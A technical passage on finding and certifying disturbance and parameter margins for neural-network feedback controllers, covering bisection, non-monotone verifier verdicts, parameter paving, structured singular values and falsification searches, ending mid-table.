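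A search with an absolute tolerance can miss a small certifiable disturbance. The disturbance in the unicycle benchmark is at most 0.0001, but bisection on [0, 1] with a tolerance of 0.001 tries no positive size below 1/1024. It would return 0 even if the tool could certify a bound of 0.0005, five times the benchmark's. Setting the tolerance relative to the lower end of the current interval avoids this.

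Each bisection step requires a complete verification. At the competition's run times, ten steps would take CORA half a minute on cruise control and CROWN-Reach more than nine hours on the quadrotor.

The choice of verifier can affect the result far more than the bisection tolerance. Saoud and colleagues bisect on ε with dReal, a solver for nonlinear constraints, in a car-following example without a neural network. They obtain 0.0121, while a method that replaces the plant with linear bounds gives 0.0042, and more bisection steps would not close this gap of about a factor of three.

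### Verdicts that are not monotone

Bisection finds the largest provable disturbance size if the tool's verdicts are monotone, meaning that the tool finds a proof at every size up to some threshold and at none above it. True safety follows this pattern. A tool's verdicts would too if a larger disturbance set always produced a larger enclosure, but many tools adapt their calculations to the set, so a larger set can get a better calculation and a smaller enclosure.

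The network verifier CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, contains such a choice. If a ReLU's input ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, CROWN bounds the ReLU from below by a line through the origin, with slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise. This minimises the area between the line and the ReLU, but the other slope is sometimes better for proving the requirement.

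An invented network shows the consequence. Its input x lies between −ε and ε. It computes z = 10·ReLU(x − 0.1) − 1 and outputs f = ReLU(z) − z, and the requirement is f ≥ −0.5. Since ReLU(z) is never less than z, the output is never negative, and the requirement holds at every ε. For ε above 0.1, z ranges from −1 to 10ε − 2. Three cases follow:

- Up to ε = 0.2, z is never positive, and CROWN loses nothing.
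- Between 0.2 and 0.3, z can be positive but stays below 1, so the slope is 0. CROWN replaces ReLU(z) with 0 and obtains the bound f ≥ 2 − 10ε, which is good enough only up to ε = 0.25.
- From 0.3 upwards the slope is 1. CROWN replaces ReLU(z) with z, the two terms cancel, and the bound is f ≥ 0.

A search that starts at 0.07 with a tolerance of 0.02 produces these verdicts:

| ε | Bound on f | Verdict | Bracket afterwards |
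|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | verified | none yet |
| 0.07 | 1 | verified | none yet |
| 0.14 | 0.6 | verified | none yet |
| 0.28 | −0.8 | unknown | [0.14, 0.28] |
| 0.21 | −0.1 | verified | [0.21, 0.28] |
| 0.245 | −0.45 | verified | [0.245, 0.28] |
| 0.2625 | −0.625 | unknown | [0.245, 0.2625] |

The search returns 0.245, although a run at 0.3 or even 300 would have produced a proof. If it had started at 0.1, it would have found proofs at 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and every later size it tried.

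The answer of 0.245 is still sound, because a proof at one size also holds at all smaller sizes, including those where the tool returned "unknown". For example, a proof at 0.3 would also cover 0.28. The algorithm raises the lower end only after a proof, so the reported number is a valid certified radius whatever the pattern of verdicts. If the verdicts are not monotone, however, it may not be the largest radius the tool can prove.

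Reachability tools for closed loops make many more such choices. A tool that adapts its time step may take shorter, more accurate steps when the set is large. Another tool may split a set only when its half-width r exceeds 0.1. If the error is r² and the proof needs an error of at most 0.008, this tool succeeds at r = 0.08 and fails at 0.095, where the error is 0.009. At 0.105 it splits the set in two, the error in each half falls below 0.003, and it succeeds again. Simplifying a zonotope can have the same effect, since the tool may merge different segments at different set sizes. If the tool has a time limit, the load on the computer can also change the verdict.

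### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to try a grid of sizes above the last success. Starting with the largest makes sense because a proof at one size also covers every smaller size. In the example, a grid from 0.35 down to 0.26 in steps of 0.01 would have succeeded on its first run. If every run fails, the grid takes ten runs, as many as a whole bisection, and it can still miss a provable range narrower than its spacing.

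A quick search for violations before the bisection saves runs, because a concrete violation shows where the grid should end. In a car example in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019), the car reaches the goal in simulations where a disturbance smaller than 0.5 always opposes its acceleration. The reachability method guarantees arrival for disturbances up to 0.25. If the simulation at 0.5 fails, a bisection can start with the bracket [0, 0.5] and skip the doubling.

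Near the boundary, the user can also tighten the enclosures by splitting the input set, which adds little time if the pieces run in parallel. On one test problem, DiffReach, the tool of Shen and Chou, took 2.1 ms to compute sets with a volume of 91.9. With the input set in eight pieces, it took 4.8 ms and the volume fell to 27.6. Splitting helped less for a robot arm with ten joints, where 512 pieces took seven times as long as one and narrowed the range of the arm's tip by only 13% in one direction and 27% in the other. A sensible search uses fast settings until a run fails, then repeats that run with more pieces before lowering the upper end of the search interval.

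Later runs can reuse some of the work from earlier ones. Suppose a tool splits the initial set into 225 pieces and, at ε = 0.4, proves safety for all but five. The 220 successful proofs also hold at ε = 0.2, so the next run needs to check only the other five. Enclosures computed for a smaller disturbance can't be reused as proofs for a larger one, because they may not contain the trajectories that the larger disturbance produces. They can still serve as first guesses for the intervals that the tool must validate.

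### Time-outs

A run can fail to give a proof because it reaches its time limit or because it finishes with an enclosure that is too large. More time can change the result in the first case, but usually not in the second unless the user also changes the settings. Bisection can treat both cases as "no proof" and remain sound, but an early time-out removes a large part of the range from the search. For example, if the run at 0.5 times out in a search on [0, 1], bisection never tests the upper half.

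The same problem can arise inside a verifier. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) proves safety for all time by looking for an invariant set. Its procedure assumes a range for the network's input and uses an ordinary network verifier to bound the commands on that range. It then computes which inputs those commands and the disturbance can produce through the plant. If all of these inputs lie inside the assumed range, the proof is complete. Otherwise the procedure repeats with a range slightly larger than the one it just computed. It stops without a proof if the bounds exceed the limits on state, measurement or command, or after 200 rounds.

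The procedure needs more rounds as the disturbance approaches the largest provable size. For the earlier invented bound r_{k+1} = 0.5 r_k + r_k² + ε, an invariant interval exists up to ε = 0.0625. With the same rule of enlarging the range by a factor of 1.000001, the procedure needs about 100 rounds at ε = 0.06 and about 360 at ε = 0.0624. A limit of 200 rounds would therefore leave ε = 0.0624 unproven, although a proof exists.

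It helps to record time-outs separately. When the bisection ends, the user can rerun the smallest disturbance size that timed out with a longer time limit and, if that run produces a proof, resume the search from there.

### Gradient steps instead of halving

Bisection uses only the verdict at each ε and ignores how far the enclosure was from the unsafe set. A differentiable reachability tool can also compute how fast that distance shrinks as ε grows, and Newton's method uses this rate to estimate the ε at which the distance reaches zero.

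Suppose the bound from the last example must stay below 0.3 for five periods. At ε = 0.1 it reaches 0.2826, and its slope with respect to ε is 4.15, so Newton's method gives 0.1 + 0.0174/4.15 = 0.1042. A second step gives 0.1041, which is correct to four decimal places. Bisection on [0, 1] would need 14 runs for that precision. But the bound curves upwards, so Newton's steps approach the limit from above, where the bound exceeds 0.3 and there is no proof. The user has to reduce ε slightly and obtain an ordinary proof at the final value.

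Shen and Chou use gradients to tighten reachable sets, train networks and refine planned actions. Twenty of their gradient iterations took 108 ms, compared with 2.1 ms for one plain run, so each iteration took about as long as two and a half runs. At that rate, the two Newton steps above would take about as long as five runs, which is still fewer than 14.

Bisection still works in some cases where gradient-based searches fail. If a tool changes a slope, a time step or a split at some ε, the distance jumps, and the derivative does not predict the jump. If the enclosure grows without bound, there is no useful derivative. In Shen and Chou's tests over long horizons, 42% of the continuous-time runs produced sets of infinite volume, and splitting reduced this to 24%. Bisection treats a run with an infinite set like any other run that finds no proof. A combined search can use the Newton step when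 it falls inside the current bracket and the midpoint otherwise. Saoud and colleagues' methods for linear plants avoid the search by making ε a variable in a single optimisation problem.

### From image classifiers to closed loops

The practice comes from research on image classifiers, where researchers ask how far an image's pixels can change before the network assigns the image to another class. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) describes bisection with an exact solver, which either finds a misclassified image within the given distance or proves that there is none. Every failed proof therefore comes with a misclassified image, the results are monotone in the distance, and bisection converges to the true margin. But Reluplex, an exact solver, can take hours for a single input to a network of 300 neurons.

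Weng and colleagues therefore replaced the exact solver with fast bounds. Their algorithm, Fast-Lin, computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of a rival. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, no change of size ε can make the rival win. Both bounds depend on ε through the input range of every neuron, so a formula for the largest provable ε is hard to obtain, and Fast-Lin uses a binary search instead. Weng and colleagues note that Wong and Kolter reached a similar procedure by another route in the same year and used Newton's method. CROWN kept the binary search and added the adaptive slopes, which increased the certified radius by up to 26% over Fast-Lin. The adaptive slopes thus give better results on average, although they interrupt the proofs in the invented network.

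A classifier runs once on a disturbed input, but in a closed loop the disturbance can enter and the network can run at every time step. Wang, Weng and Daniel still use binary search, but testing each value now takes up to 200 rounds of the procedure, and each round calls a network verifier, so testing ten values can take 2,000 verifier calls.

The test case is a neural network that balances a pole on a cart, with an error in the measured angle of the pole. The largest certified error depends on how far the pole is allowed to lean, so the result is a curve rather than a single radius. For a limit of about 0.7 degrees, the method certifies a measurement error of up to about 0.074 degrees at every step, for all time. A standard condition from robust control, which uses only a bound on how steeply the network's output changes, certifies at most 0.014 degrees however far the pole may lean. The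 certificates hold for a linearised model of the cart and pole that starts exactly upright and at rest.

### How the initial set, horizon and norm change the number

Enlarging the initial set can lower the true margin but never raise it. Saoud and colleagues give the example of a linear system that must be in a target box after three steps. It tolerates disturbances of up to 0.417 from the starting point (−4, −4), but only 0.1166 from (−4, 6). The margin for the whole square with these points as two of its corners is also 0.1166. They prove that checking the corners is enough for a linear system with a convex requirement, but with a neural network in the loop, the worst starting point may lie anywhere in the square.

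The effect of a longer horizon on the margin depends on the requirement. If the state must stay safe throughout, a longer horizon adds conditions, so the margin cannot rise. If the state must reach a goal at some time before the end, a longer horizon gives it more chances, so the margin cannot fall. If the state must be in the goal exactly at the end, the margin can rise or fall.

As the horizon grows, a tool's certified radius can fall faster than the true margin. In the example with the bound r_k, suppose the state must stay within 0.3. Over one period, the tool can certify the true margin, 0.3. Over five periods, the true margin is 0.155 and the tool certifies 0.104. For all time, the true margin is 0.15 and the tool certifies 0.0625. Most of the drop in the certified radius after five periods comes from the conservatism that the longer horizon adds.

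The norm determines which disturbances count as equally large. Published work on classifiers uses at least three norms: the largest change to any pixel, the Euclidean length of the changes, and the sum of their absolute values. For a small digit classifier with two layers, Weng and colleagues report average Fast-Lin radii of 0.031, 0.63 and 3.9 in these norms. A larger radius in one norm than in another does not mean the network is more robust in that norm.

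In a closed loop, the norm also determines how disturbances at different time steps are combined. The invented plant requires 2d(0) + d(1) to stay within 0.9, so its true margin is 0.3 when ε bounds each push separately. If ε instead bounds the Euclidean length of the pair, the margin is 0.9/√5, or about 0.40. If it bounds the sum of the two magnitudes, the margin is 0.45. Wang, Weng and Daniel bound the error at every step, which allows its total energy to grow without limit. Methods that bound total energy certify a different quantity, even for the same controller.

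### What a report must state

Anyone who publishes a certified radius should give:

- the plant model, the network and the control period;
- the place where the disturbance enters, whether it can change during a run, and the norm and unit of ε;
- the initial set, the requirement and the horizon;
- the largest size with a proof, rounded down;
- the smallest larger size that the search tried without finding a proof, and whether that run ended as unknown, timed out or found a violation;
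- the starting size, the tolerance and any grid of extra runs;
- the tool's version, settings, time limit and hardware.

Rounding matters because reporting a radius of 0.2496 as 0.25 overstates what has been proved. For the search in the table, the two sizes would be 0.245, which was verified, and 0.2625, whose status is unknown.

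## From one magnitude to parameter intervals and boxes

A single number ε can bound gusts or sensor errors. An unknown mass, however, has both a lowest and a highest value that the controller can handle, so the search has to find an interval. Most vehicles have several unknown parameters, and the search then has to find a box, with one interval for each parameter.

### A parameter as a state that never changes

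Suppose a network controls a cart whose friction coefficient p lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The user adds p to the plant's states with the equation p(k+1) = p(k), or dp/dt = 0 in continuous time, and enters 0.8 to 1.2 as its initial range. The network's inputs stay the same because p is not measured. A proof that holds for this enlarged initial set covers every friction coefficient in the range. Unlike a disturbance, which may take a new value at every step, p keeps its initial value for the whole run.

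An invented loop shows how much it can matter whether a parameter is constant or varies. The controller overcorrects every deviation, so that x(k+1) = −x(k) + b, where b is an unknown actuator offset. If the state starts at 0, a constant offset makes it alternate between b and 0. An offset of magnitude ε that can change sign at every step can move the state ε further from 0 each time, to a distance of 10ε after ten steps. If x must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps, the loop therefore tolerates a constant offset of magnitude up to 1, but a varying one only up to 0.1.

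To certify a constant offset near 1, a tool must keep track of how x and b are related. A zonotope can do this with one line segment along which both vary, so the two terms cancel at the second step. A tool that replaces the set with a box after every step loses this relationship and has to allow for the largest x together with the worst b. It therefore certifies only 0.1, which is sound for a constant offset but ten times too small.

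CORA's *Reachability Analysis for Continuous Systems* describes separate implementations for linear plants with constant parameters and those with parameters that vary arbitrarily over time. A proof for varying parameters also covers constant ones, but not the other way round.

Treating unknown parameters as extra states makes the computation harder. For example, friction times speed becomes a product of two states, so a linear plant becomes nonlinear and the tool can no longer map its sets exactly. The set description also grows. Adding three unknown parameters to a plant with 12 states increases the number of terms in a general cubic from 455 to 816.

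### The two sides of one parameter

For one parameter with nominal value p₀, the user can run two bisections. One finds the largest a for which the tool proves safety on [p₀ − a, p₀], and the other finds the largest b for which it proves safety on [p₀, p₀ + b]. If the parameter stays constant during a run, the two proofs together cover [p₀ − a, p₀ + b], because every value in that range lies in one of the two intervals. A varying parameter may cross p₀ during a run, so the tool has to prove safety on the whole interval at once.

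A parameter can often move further from its nominal value in one direction than in the other, because the loop fails for different reasons on each side. In an invented example, the plant is x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + g·u(k) and the network outputs exactly u = −x. The actuator gain g is nominally 1, and x starts between −1 and 1 and must stay there. Each step multiplies the state by 1.2 − g, so the loop is safe for gains from 0.2 to 2.2. Below 0.2 the actuator is too weak to stop the state from growing, and above 2.2 each correction overshoots zero by more than the original deviation. The gain can therefore fall by 0.8 or rise by 1.2. A search limited to intervals symmetric about 1 would stop at 0.2 to 1.8 and miss the safe gains between 1.8 and 2.2.

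Whether a range looks symmetric also depends on the scale. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024), in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers*, certify a controller for plant gains between about 0.70 and 1.43 times the nominal gain. The gain can therefore fall by about 30% or rise by about 43%, which is a factor of about 1.43 in either direction. For gains, a search that multiplies and divides the nominal value by a common factor is often more natural than one that adds and subtracts a common amount.

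Timing alone can create a hole in the set of safe values like the one Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose a network commands a constant speed of 10 m/s to a vehicle 60 m from a level crossing, and a train blocks the crossing from 4 to 5 seconds after the start. The actuator has gain g, so it delivers g times the commanded speed and the vehicle arrives after 6/g seconds. The vehicle arrives after the train has gone at the nominal gain of 1, collides with it at gains from 1.2 to 1.5, and crosses ahead of it at any higher gain.

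The statement "every gain from 1 to 1 + w is safe" is still monotone in w, since it is true when w is below 0.2 and false otherwise. Bisection on w therefore works, but it can't find the safe gains beyond the hole. Those gains need a separate proof, and they may matter if, for example, the manufacturer also sells a faster actuator with a gain between 1.6 and 1.8.

### Why there is no single largest box

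With two parameters, a wider range for one can require a narrower range for the other. In the invented plant above, suppose the growth factor a is also uncertain, with a nominal value of 1.2. Each step multiplies the state by a − g, so the loop is safe when a and g differ by at most 1. If a may deviate from its nominal value by up to α in either direction and g by up to β, the largest possible value of a − g is 0.2 + α + β. The box of possible (a, g) values is therefore safe exactly when α + β ≤ 0.8.

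Either parameter can deviate by 0.8 on its own, but if both deviate by 0.8 at once, they can reach a = 2.0 and g = 0.2, and the state then grows by a factor of 1.8 per step. Junnarkar and colleagues describe a more extreme case from classical control. Engineers often state separate margins for changes in the plant's gain and in its phase (the timing of its response to an oscillating command). A loop can have large margins for both, yet an arbitrarily small simultaneous change in gain and phase can destabilise it.

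There are at least three ways to choose among the safe boxes.

The engineer can fix the shape of the box and scale it. If a is uncertain by 0.1 and g by 0.3, the box with α = 0.1λ and β = 0.3λ is safe up to λ = 2. This needs only one bisection, and λ is easy to interpret, since λ = 2 means that the loop tolerates twice the expected uncertainty. However, the answer depends on the assumed shape, and the scaling stops as soon as one combination of values fails, even if one of the ranges could still grow.

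Another option is to maximise the box's volume, which for two parameters is its area. Among boxes centred on the nominal values, α = β = 0.4 gives the largest area. If the box may extend further on one side, its area can be larger still, but many different boxes then share the maximum. The table compares four safe boxes for the invented plant.

| Choice | Growth factor a | Gain g | Area |
|---|---|---|---|
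| Scaled from the expected uncertainty | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.48 |
| Largest area, centred | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.4 | 0.64 |
| Largest area, off-centre | 0.6 to 1.6 | 0.6 to 1.6 | 1.00 |
| Also largest area, off-centre | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 1.00 |

If a worn actuator may lose half its gain, only the box with the smallest area and the last box in the table cover that loss, and the last box allows only a slightly larger growth factor. Volume is a poor guide for choosing a box because doubling the range of a parameter the engineer already knows well increases it as much as doubling the range of one that is hard to measure.

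The engineer can also trace the trade-off between α and β by using bisection to find the largest β that the tool can prove for each of several values of α. Nine values of α from 0 to 0.8 would give β = 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to 0, and would take about 90 runs if each bisection takes ten. Earlier results can shorten later searches, since widening the range of a cannot increase the true limit for g. With three parameters and nine values for each of two of them, the same procedure needs 81 bisections. If the parameters are constant, the guarantee holds on the union of all the proved boxes, so the engineer need not choose one.

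### Paving the parameter space

Even that union misses some safe combinations. In the invented plant, the combination a = 3 and g = 3 is safe, but no safe box contains both it and the nominal point. Paving instead maps the whole parameter space. It uses a form of branch-and-bound, which divides a problem into parts, tries to settle each part with a bound, and further divides only the parts that the bound doesn't settle.

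*Solving quantified constraint satisfaction problems with applications to control* (2026) uses a paving algorithm in the style of SIVIA, or Set Inversion Via Interval Analysis. Applied to safety, it works as follows:

1. Take a box of parameter values from the list, beginning with the whole space.
2. Try to prove that the loop is safe for every value in the box. If this succeeds, mark the box safe.
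3. Otherwise, try to prove that the loop is unsafe for every value in the box. If this succeeds, mark the box unsafe.
4. If neither proof succeeds, split the box and return the parts to the list, unless they would be smaller than a chosen limit. In that case, mark the box undecided.

A simulated violation at one parameter value shows that the box containing it cannot be proved safe, so the algorithm can skip the safety proof for that box. It does not show that every value in the box is unsafe. A reachability tool can prove this if the user fixes one initial state and one sequence of disturbances. If the enclosure for all parameter values in the box lies entirely inside the unsafe set at some step, every one of those values leads to a violation.

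Suppose both parameters of the invented plant range from 0 to 3.2, each split cuts a box into four, and the tool's bounds are exact. The whole square and its four quarters stay undecided. The later rounds go as follows.

| Box width | Boxes tested | Undecided boxes | Share of the square undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 16 | 10 | 63% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 22 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 88 | 42 | 16% |
| 0.1 | 168 | 86 | 8% |

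The algorithm has tested 317 boxes by then, compared with 1,024 for a uniform grid of width 0.1. The undecided boxes lie along the two lines where a and g differ by exactly 1. A box that straddles such a line contains both safe and unsafe values, so it stays undecided however accurate the tool is. A real tool would leave a wider undecided band. *Parameter Synthesis for Markov Models* (2016), which applies the method to models with random transitions, also attributes inconclusive boxes to either a real mixture of safe and unsafe values or an approximation that is too coarse. It calls 100% coverage unrealistic and suggests a target such as 95%.

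Computation time rises steeply with the number of parameters. *Interval Superposition Arithmetic for Guaranteed Parameter Estimation* (2018) divides each of two parameter ranges into 20 pieces and obtains 400 boxes. Dividing four ranges the same way would give 160,000. CORA needed 3.2 s for the cruise-control benchmark. At one such run per box, 400 boxes would take 21 minutes and 160,000 would take almost six days. Adaptive splitting helps, but the border between safe and unsafe values has only one dimension fewer than the parameter space. Each time the boxes halve in width, the number along the border roughly doubles with two parameters and grows about 32-fold with six.

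Related methods for hybrid systems, which combine continuous motion with sudden jumps, are called parameter synthesis. A loop whose network updates its command every 0.1 s is a hybrid system. *Parameter Synthesis for Cardiac Cell Hybrid Models Using Delta-Decisions* (2014) introduces dReach, a tool that searches for parameter values that make a model reach a goal region within k jumps. If the goal is the unsafe set and dReach proves that no such values exist, the whole parameter range is safe for k jumps. *Probabilistic bounded reachability for hybrid systems* (2014) tests a reachability formula and its complement on every box, and refines the boxes where it can rule out neither.

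Most published applications of these methods concern systems without a neural network, such as models of heart cells. The most similar methods for neural controllers split quantities other than parameters. *Closing the Loop* (2026), for example, applies branch-and-bound to neural feedback systems. Its definition of these systems includes a set of initial states and a set of perturbations but no set of parameters. A user could add an unknown friction coefficient as a constant state. An unknown actuator gain is harder to include, because the network's command enters the plant through a fixed matrix in this definition.

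### The stability radius and the structured singular value

Control engineers asked how much a parameter can change long before they used neural networks, and for linear loops they have precise answers. The stability radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that makes a stable linear system unstable. If the system is dx/dt = Ax and the uncertainty enters through known matrices B and C, it is

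r = inf { ‖Δ‖ : A + BΔC is not stable }.

The entries of Δ may be real or complex. *Approximating the Real Structured Stability Radius with Frobenius Norm Bounded Perturbations* (2017) explains that the complex radius is the reciprocal of the H-infinity norm, which is the system's largest amplification at any frequency. The real radius is harder to compute, and the first constructive formula for it in the usual matrix norm dates from 1995. *Subspace Method for the Estimation of Large-Scale Structured Real Stability Radius* (2021) notes that the real radius is more appropriate for physical parameters such as mass.

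The real and complex stability radii can differ widely. For example, a hypothetical mass on a spring with the equation y″ + 0.2y′ + (1 + δ)y = 0 loses stability under a real δ only when δ reaches −1, which removes the spring. A complex δ of magnitude 0.199 can be enough, because it describes a spring whose force lags behind or runs ahead of its displacement and can therefore feed energy into an oscillation. If only the stiffness is unknown, the complex radius understates the margin by a factor of five.

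For several parameters, engineers use the structured singular value, written μ. They separate the loop into a known part M and a diagonal matrix Δ that holds the unknown deviations. At a given frequency,

μ(M) = 1 / min { σ̄(Δ) : det(I − MΔ) = 0 },

where σ̄(Δ) is the largest singular value of Δ, which for a diagonal matrix is simply the largest deviation. The determinant is zero when a signal can travel around the loop and return unchanged, which puts the loop on the edge of instability. The smallest destabilising deviation therefore has size 1/μ, and the worst frequency, where μ is largest, decides the margin.

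This amounts to scaling a box of fixed shape. If the engineer scales Δ so that entries between −1 and 1 span the expected parameter ranges, the loop stays stable throughout the box when μ is below 1 at every frequency. The box can grow by a factor of 1/μ, taken at the frequency where μ is largest. For the invented plant with expected uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.3, μ is 0.5, which matches the λ = 2 found above. *Gain-Scheduled Passive Fault-Tolerant Control Design for Dual-System UAV Transition Flight* (2025) studies an aircraft with both lifting rotors and wings, and reports μ above 1 at two design points of the yaw control and below 1 at all the others.

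*Satellite Dynamics Toolbox Library* (2023) notes that computing μ exactly is NP-hard (no known algorithm stays fast in the worst case as the problem grows), so engineers compute an upper and a lower bound instead. The upper bound proves stability up to a certain scale, as a certified radius does. The lower bound usually comes with a particular combination of parameters that destabilises the loop, so it gives a falsifying radius. If the bounds are 0.5 and 0.8, the largest factor by which the box can be scaled while the loop stays stable is between 1.25 and 2.

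The two bounds are often close in practice. *Sub-Structuring Modeling of Large Space Truss Structures for Structure/Control Optimization* (2022) finds them near each other and below 1 throughout a worst-case analysis of a spacecraft's pointing. But the algorithms perform badly when one parameter appears many times in the model, so the analysis fixes one such parameter at a series of values and computes the bounds for each. Those bounds are not strictly guaranteed to hold for the values in between.

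### What carries over to neural controllers

The idea of scaling a box between two bounds applies to any controller, but μ requires a linear loop around the uncertainty. Engineers can linearise the network near the state where the system should come to rest, but the result then holds only for small deviations from that state. Alternatively, they can keep the linear part of the network and treat each activation function as another uncertain element.

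Junnarkar and colleagues take the latter approach. For both the ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent, the output-to-input ratio and the slope lie between 0 and 1. The method uses only the bound on the ratio, combines it with a bound α on the size of the plant's uncertainty, and looks for a solution to a matrix inequality. A solution proves that the loop is stable for every uncertainty smaller than α. In the symmetric case, this covers all constant gains between (2 − α)/(2 + α) and (2 + α)/(2 − α). Bisection can then find the largest α for which a solution exists.

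Their example is a rod on a cart with α = 0.353, which gives the gain range of 0.70 to 1.43 mentioned earlier and a phase margin of at least 20 degrees. They imposed this α as a requirement, so the controller's true range may be wider. The certified range can also be smaller than the true range for a constant gain because the proof covers time-varying uncertainties and any activation functions within the same bounds. However, the proof applies to a simplified plant with a rigid rod, while the training simulation used a flexible one. To get the same guarantee for the flexible rod, an engineer would also have to show that the uncertainty covers the difference between the two models.

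A stability margin also differs from a margin for safety over a finite horizon, and neither bounds the other. A stable loop can hit an obstacle before it settles. Conversely, a loop that multiplies the state by 1.05 at every step is unstable, but a state that starts at 1 reaches only 1.28 after five steps, which is within a safety limit of 2.

Few publications from 2025 and 2026 report a certified parameter range for a neural controller, and those that certify robustness usually take the range as given. *Delay Independent Safe Control with Neural Networks* (2025) proves local stability when every entry of the plant's matrices lies in a known interval, even when signals arrive late. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) certify a pendulum controller for every gain between 0.75 and 1.25 times the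 nominal value. They fixed this range in advance and enlarged the set of safe initial states.

In the earlier paper *Robust Stability of Neural Network-controlled Nonlinear Systems with Parametric Variability*, Talukder and Kumar (2021) also fix a set of parameter values and compute how steeply the network's output may change while the loop stays stable. They allow the parameters to vary over time but assume that the resting state does not move with them. An unknown load on a robot arm can break this assumption, because the arm may settle lower under a heavier load.

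Such methods can be used to search for the largest certifiable parameter range by bisecting on its width, provided that the set of initial states stays fixed. If the method may shrink that set at each step, a wider range may be certified only because the set is smaller.

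## Finding the smallest disturbance that breaks the controller

The milder the disturbance behind a violation, the tighter the upper bound that it puts on the true margin. For a disturbance sequence d, let ‖d‖ be the largest absolute value it takes at any step. The search for the mildest violation is then the problem

minimise ‖d‖ subject to the trajectory under d violating ψ.

If the initial state may vary, the search covers it too. The infimum of this problem is the true margin ε*, because no disturbance smaller than ε* violates the requirement and every bound above ε* admits one that does. A perfect search would return ε*, but actual searches get stuck or run out of simulations, so their falsifying radius may be larger than ε*. Zhang and colleagues state the problem for plant parameters and aim to find the violating values closest to the nominal ones.

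The search should minimise the same norm that the certificate uses. Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the related task of finding the most likely failure. If the disturbances are independent and Gaussian with equal variance, this is the failure with the smallest Euclidean length. The invented plant from the first section fails when 2d(0) + d(1) exceeds 0.9, and the shortest such pair lies just beyond (0.36, 0.18). Measured by its peak, this pair gives a falsifying radius of 0.36, but a constant disturbance just above 0.3 also makes the plant fail.

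### The robustness value

A safe-or-unsafe verdict doesn't show how close a trajectory came to failing, so most falsification tools guide their search with a robustness value ρ. It is positive when the trajectory meets the requirement and negative when it fails. If the requirement is that a car's speed stay at or below 120 for the first 20 seconds, ρ is 120 minus the peak speed in that time. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) shows two runs of a simulated car. Full throttle early in the run and none afterwards gives ρ = 0.42, a near miss, while full throttle throughout gives ρ = −0.21, a violation.

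The value of a longer formula is computed from the values of its parts. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "eventually" takes the maximum, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. A search can approach a violation by lowering ρ, even if every run so far has been safe.

The minima and maxima also make the problem harder, because only the worst instant of a run determines ρ, and the slope of ρ jumps when another instant becomes the worst. Units matter too. If a requirement combines engine speed, with values in the thousands of revolutions per minute, and car speed, with values in the tens, one signal can hide changes in the other.

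Many tools therefore use derivative-free methods. CMA-ES is a common choice. It is an evolutionary algorithm that samples candidates around a moving centre and reshapes its sampling distribution towards the best ones. If the model is known and differentiable, the search can use gradients instead. In the invented plant, once both pushes are slightly positive, ρ = 0.9 − 2d(0) − d(1). Both derivatives are negative, so one step that raises each push to ε reaches the worst case.

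### Combining size and violation

The simplest method fixes ε, minimises ρ over all disturbances within that bound, and repeats this at other values of ε. After a violation, the next ε can be set below the peak of the violating disturbance. Bisection is less reliable here than in verification, because an unsuccessful search doesn't prove that no violation exists. If the search at ε = 0.4 misses every violation, a bisection on [0, 0.8] moves upwards and never tries 0.35. It helps to start each search from the last violating disturbance, scaled down to the new bound, and to repeat unsuccessful searches from other starting points.

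Another design combines size and robustness in one objective, such as ρ + λ‖d‖ with a fixed weight λ, but sometimes no weight makes the smallest violating disturbance the unique minimum. For steady pushes of size ε up to 0.5, the invented plant has ρ = 0.9 − 3ε, so the objective is 0.9 + (λ − 3)ε. Its minimum is at the largest allowed push when λ is below 3 and at zero, where nothing fails, when λ is above 3. No value of λ gives a unique minimum at the threshold of 0.3. A better objective returns ‖d‖ for every violating disturbance and, for every safe one, ρ plus a constant larger than any allowed size.

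An adversary whose reward does not penalize the size of its disturbances will not find small ones. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), the learned adversary tends to stay at the limits of the allowed perturbation for this reason. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) instead uses the ratio of the controller's cost to the disturbance, which needs no weight λ. With peak deviation as the cost, a steady push on the invented plant has a ratio of 3 and an alternating one has a ratio of 1. The ratio shows which pattern is more harmful, but it is the same for every steady push up to 0.5, so the user still has to scale the pattern to find where violation begins.

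Zhang and colleagues separate the two goals into layers:

1. The upper layer proposes a batch of parameter deviations.
2. For each deviation, the lower layer searches for the trajectory with the lowest ρ.
3. The upper layer scores each deviation by its distance from the nominal values and by that lowest ρ.
4. It records the closest violation so far and uses the scores to propose the next batch.

They also test a heuristic for the upper layer that compares the worst trajectory at a deviation with the worst trajectory at the nominal values, using the cosine of the angle between them. They reason that a trained controller overfits to its training conditions, so a very different worst trajectory suggests that failure is near. For the small racing car in their example, two deviations of sizes 0.190 and 0.184 have almost equal robustness values, 0.130 and 0.125. The heuristic favours the first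 because its similarity score is lower, 0.900 compared with 0.995.

### Describing the disturbance with a few numbers

A disturbance that may change at each of 500 control steps has 500 free values. Stanford AI Lab notes that finding a disturbance sequence is much harder than finding a single disturbance. Tools therefore search over values at a few control points and hold or interpolate them in between. In the speeding example, seven points describe the throttle and three the brake, so the search covers ten numbers.

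This economy can hide the worst case. Take the loop x(k+1) = −x(k) + b(k) from the previous section, which starts at 0, must stay between −1 and 1 for ten steps and is most sensitive to an offset that changes sign at every step. If the control points are equally spaced and the search holds each value until the next one, even a perfect optimiser finds violations only above these sizes:

| Control points | Steps per value | Violations begin above |
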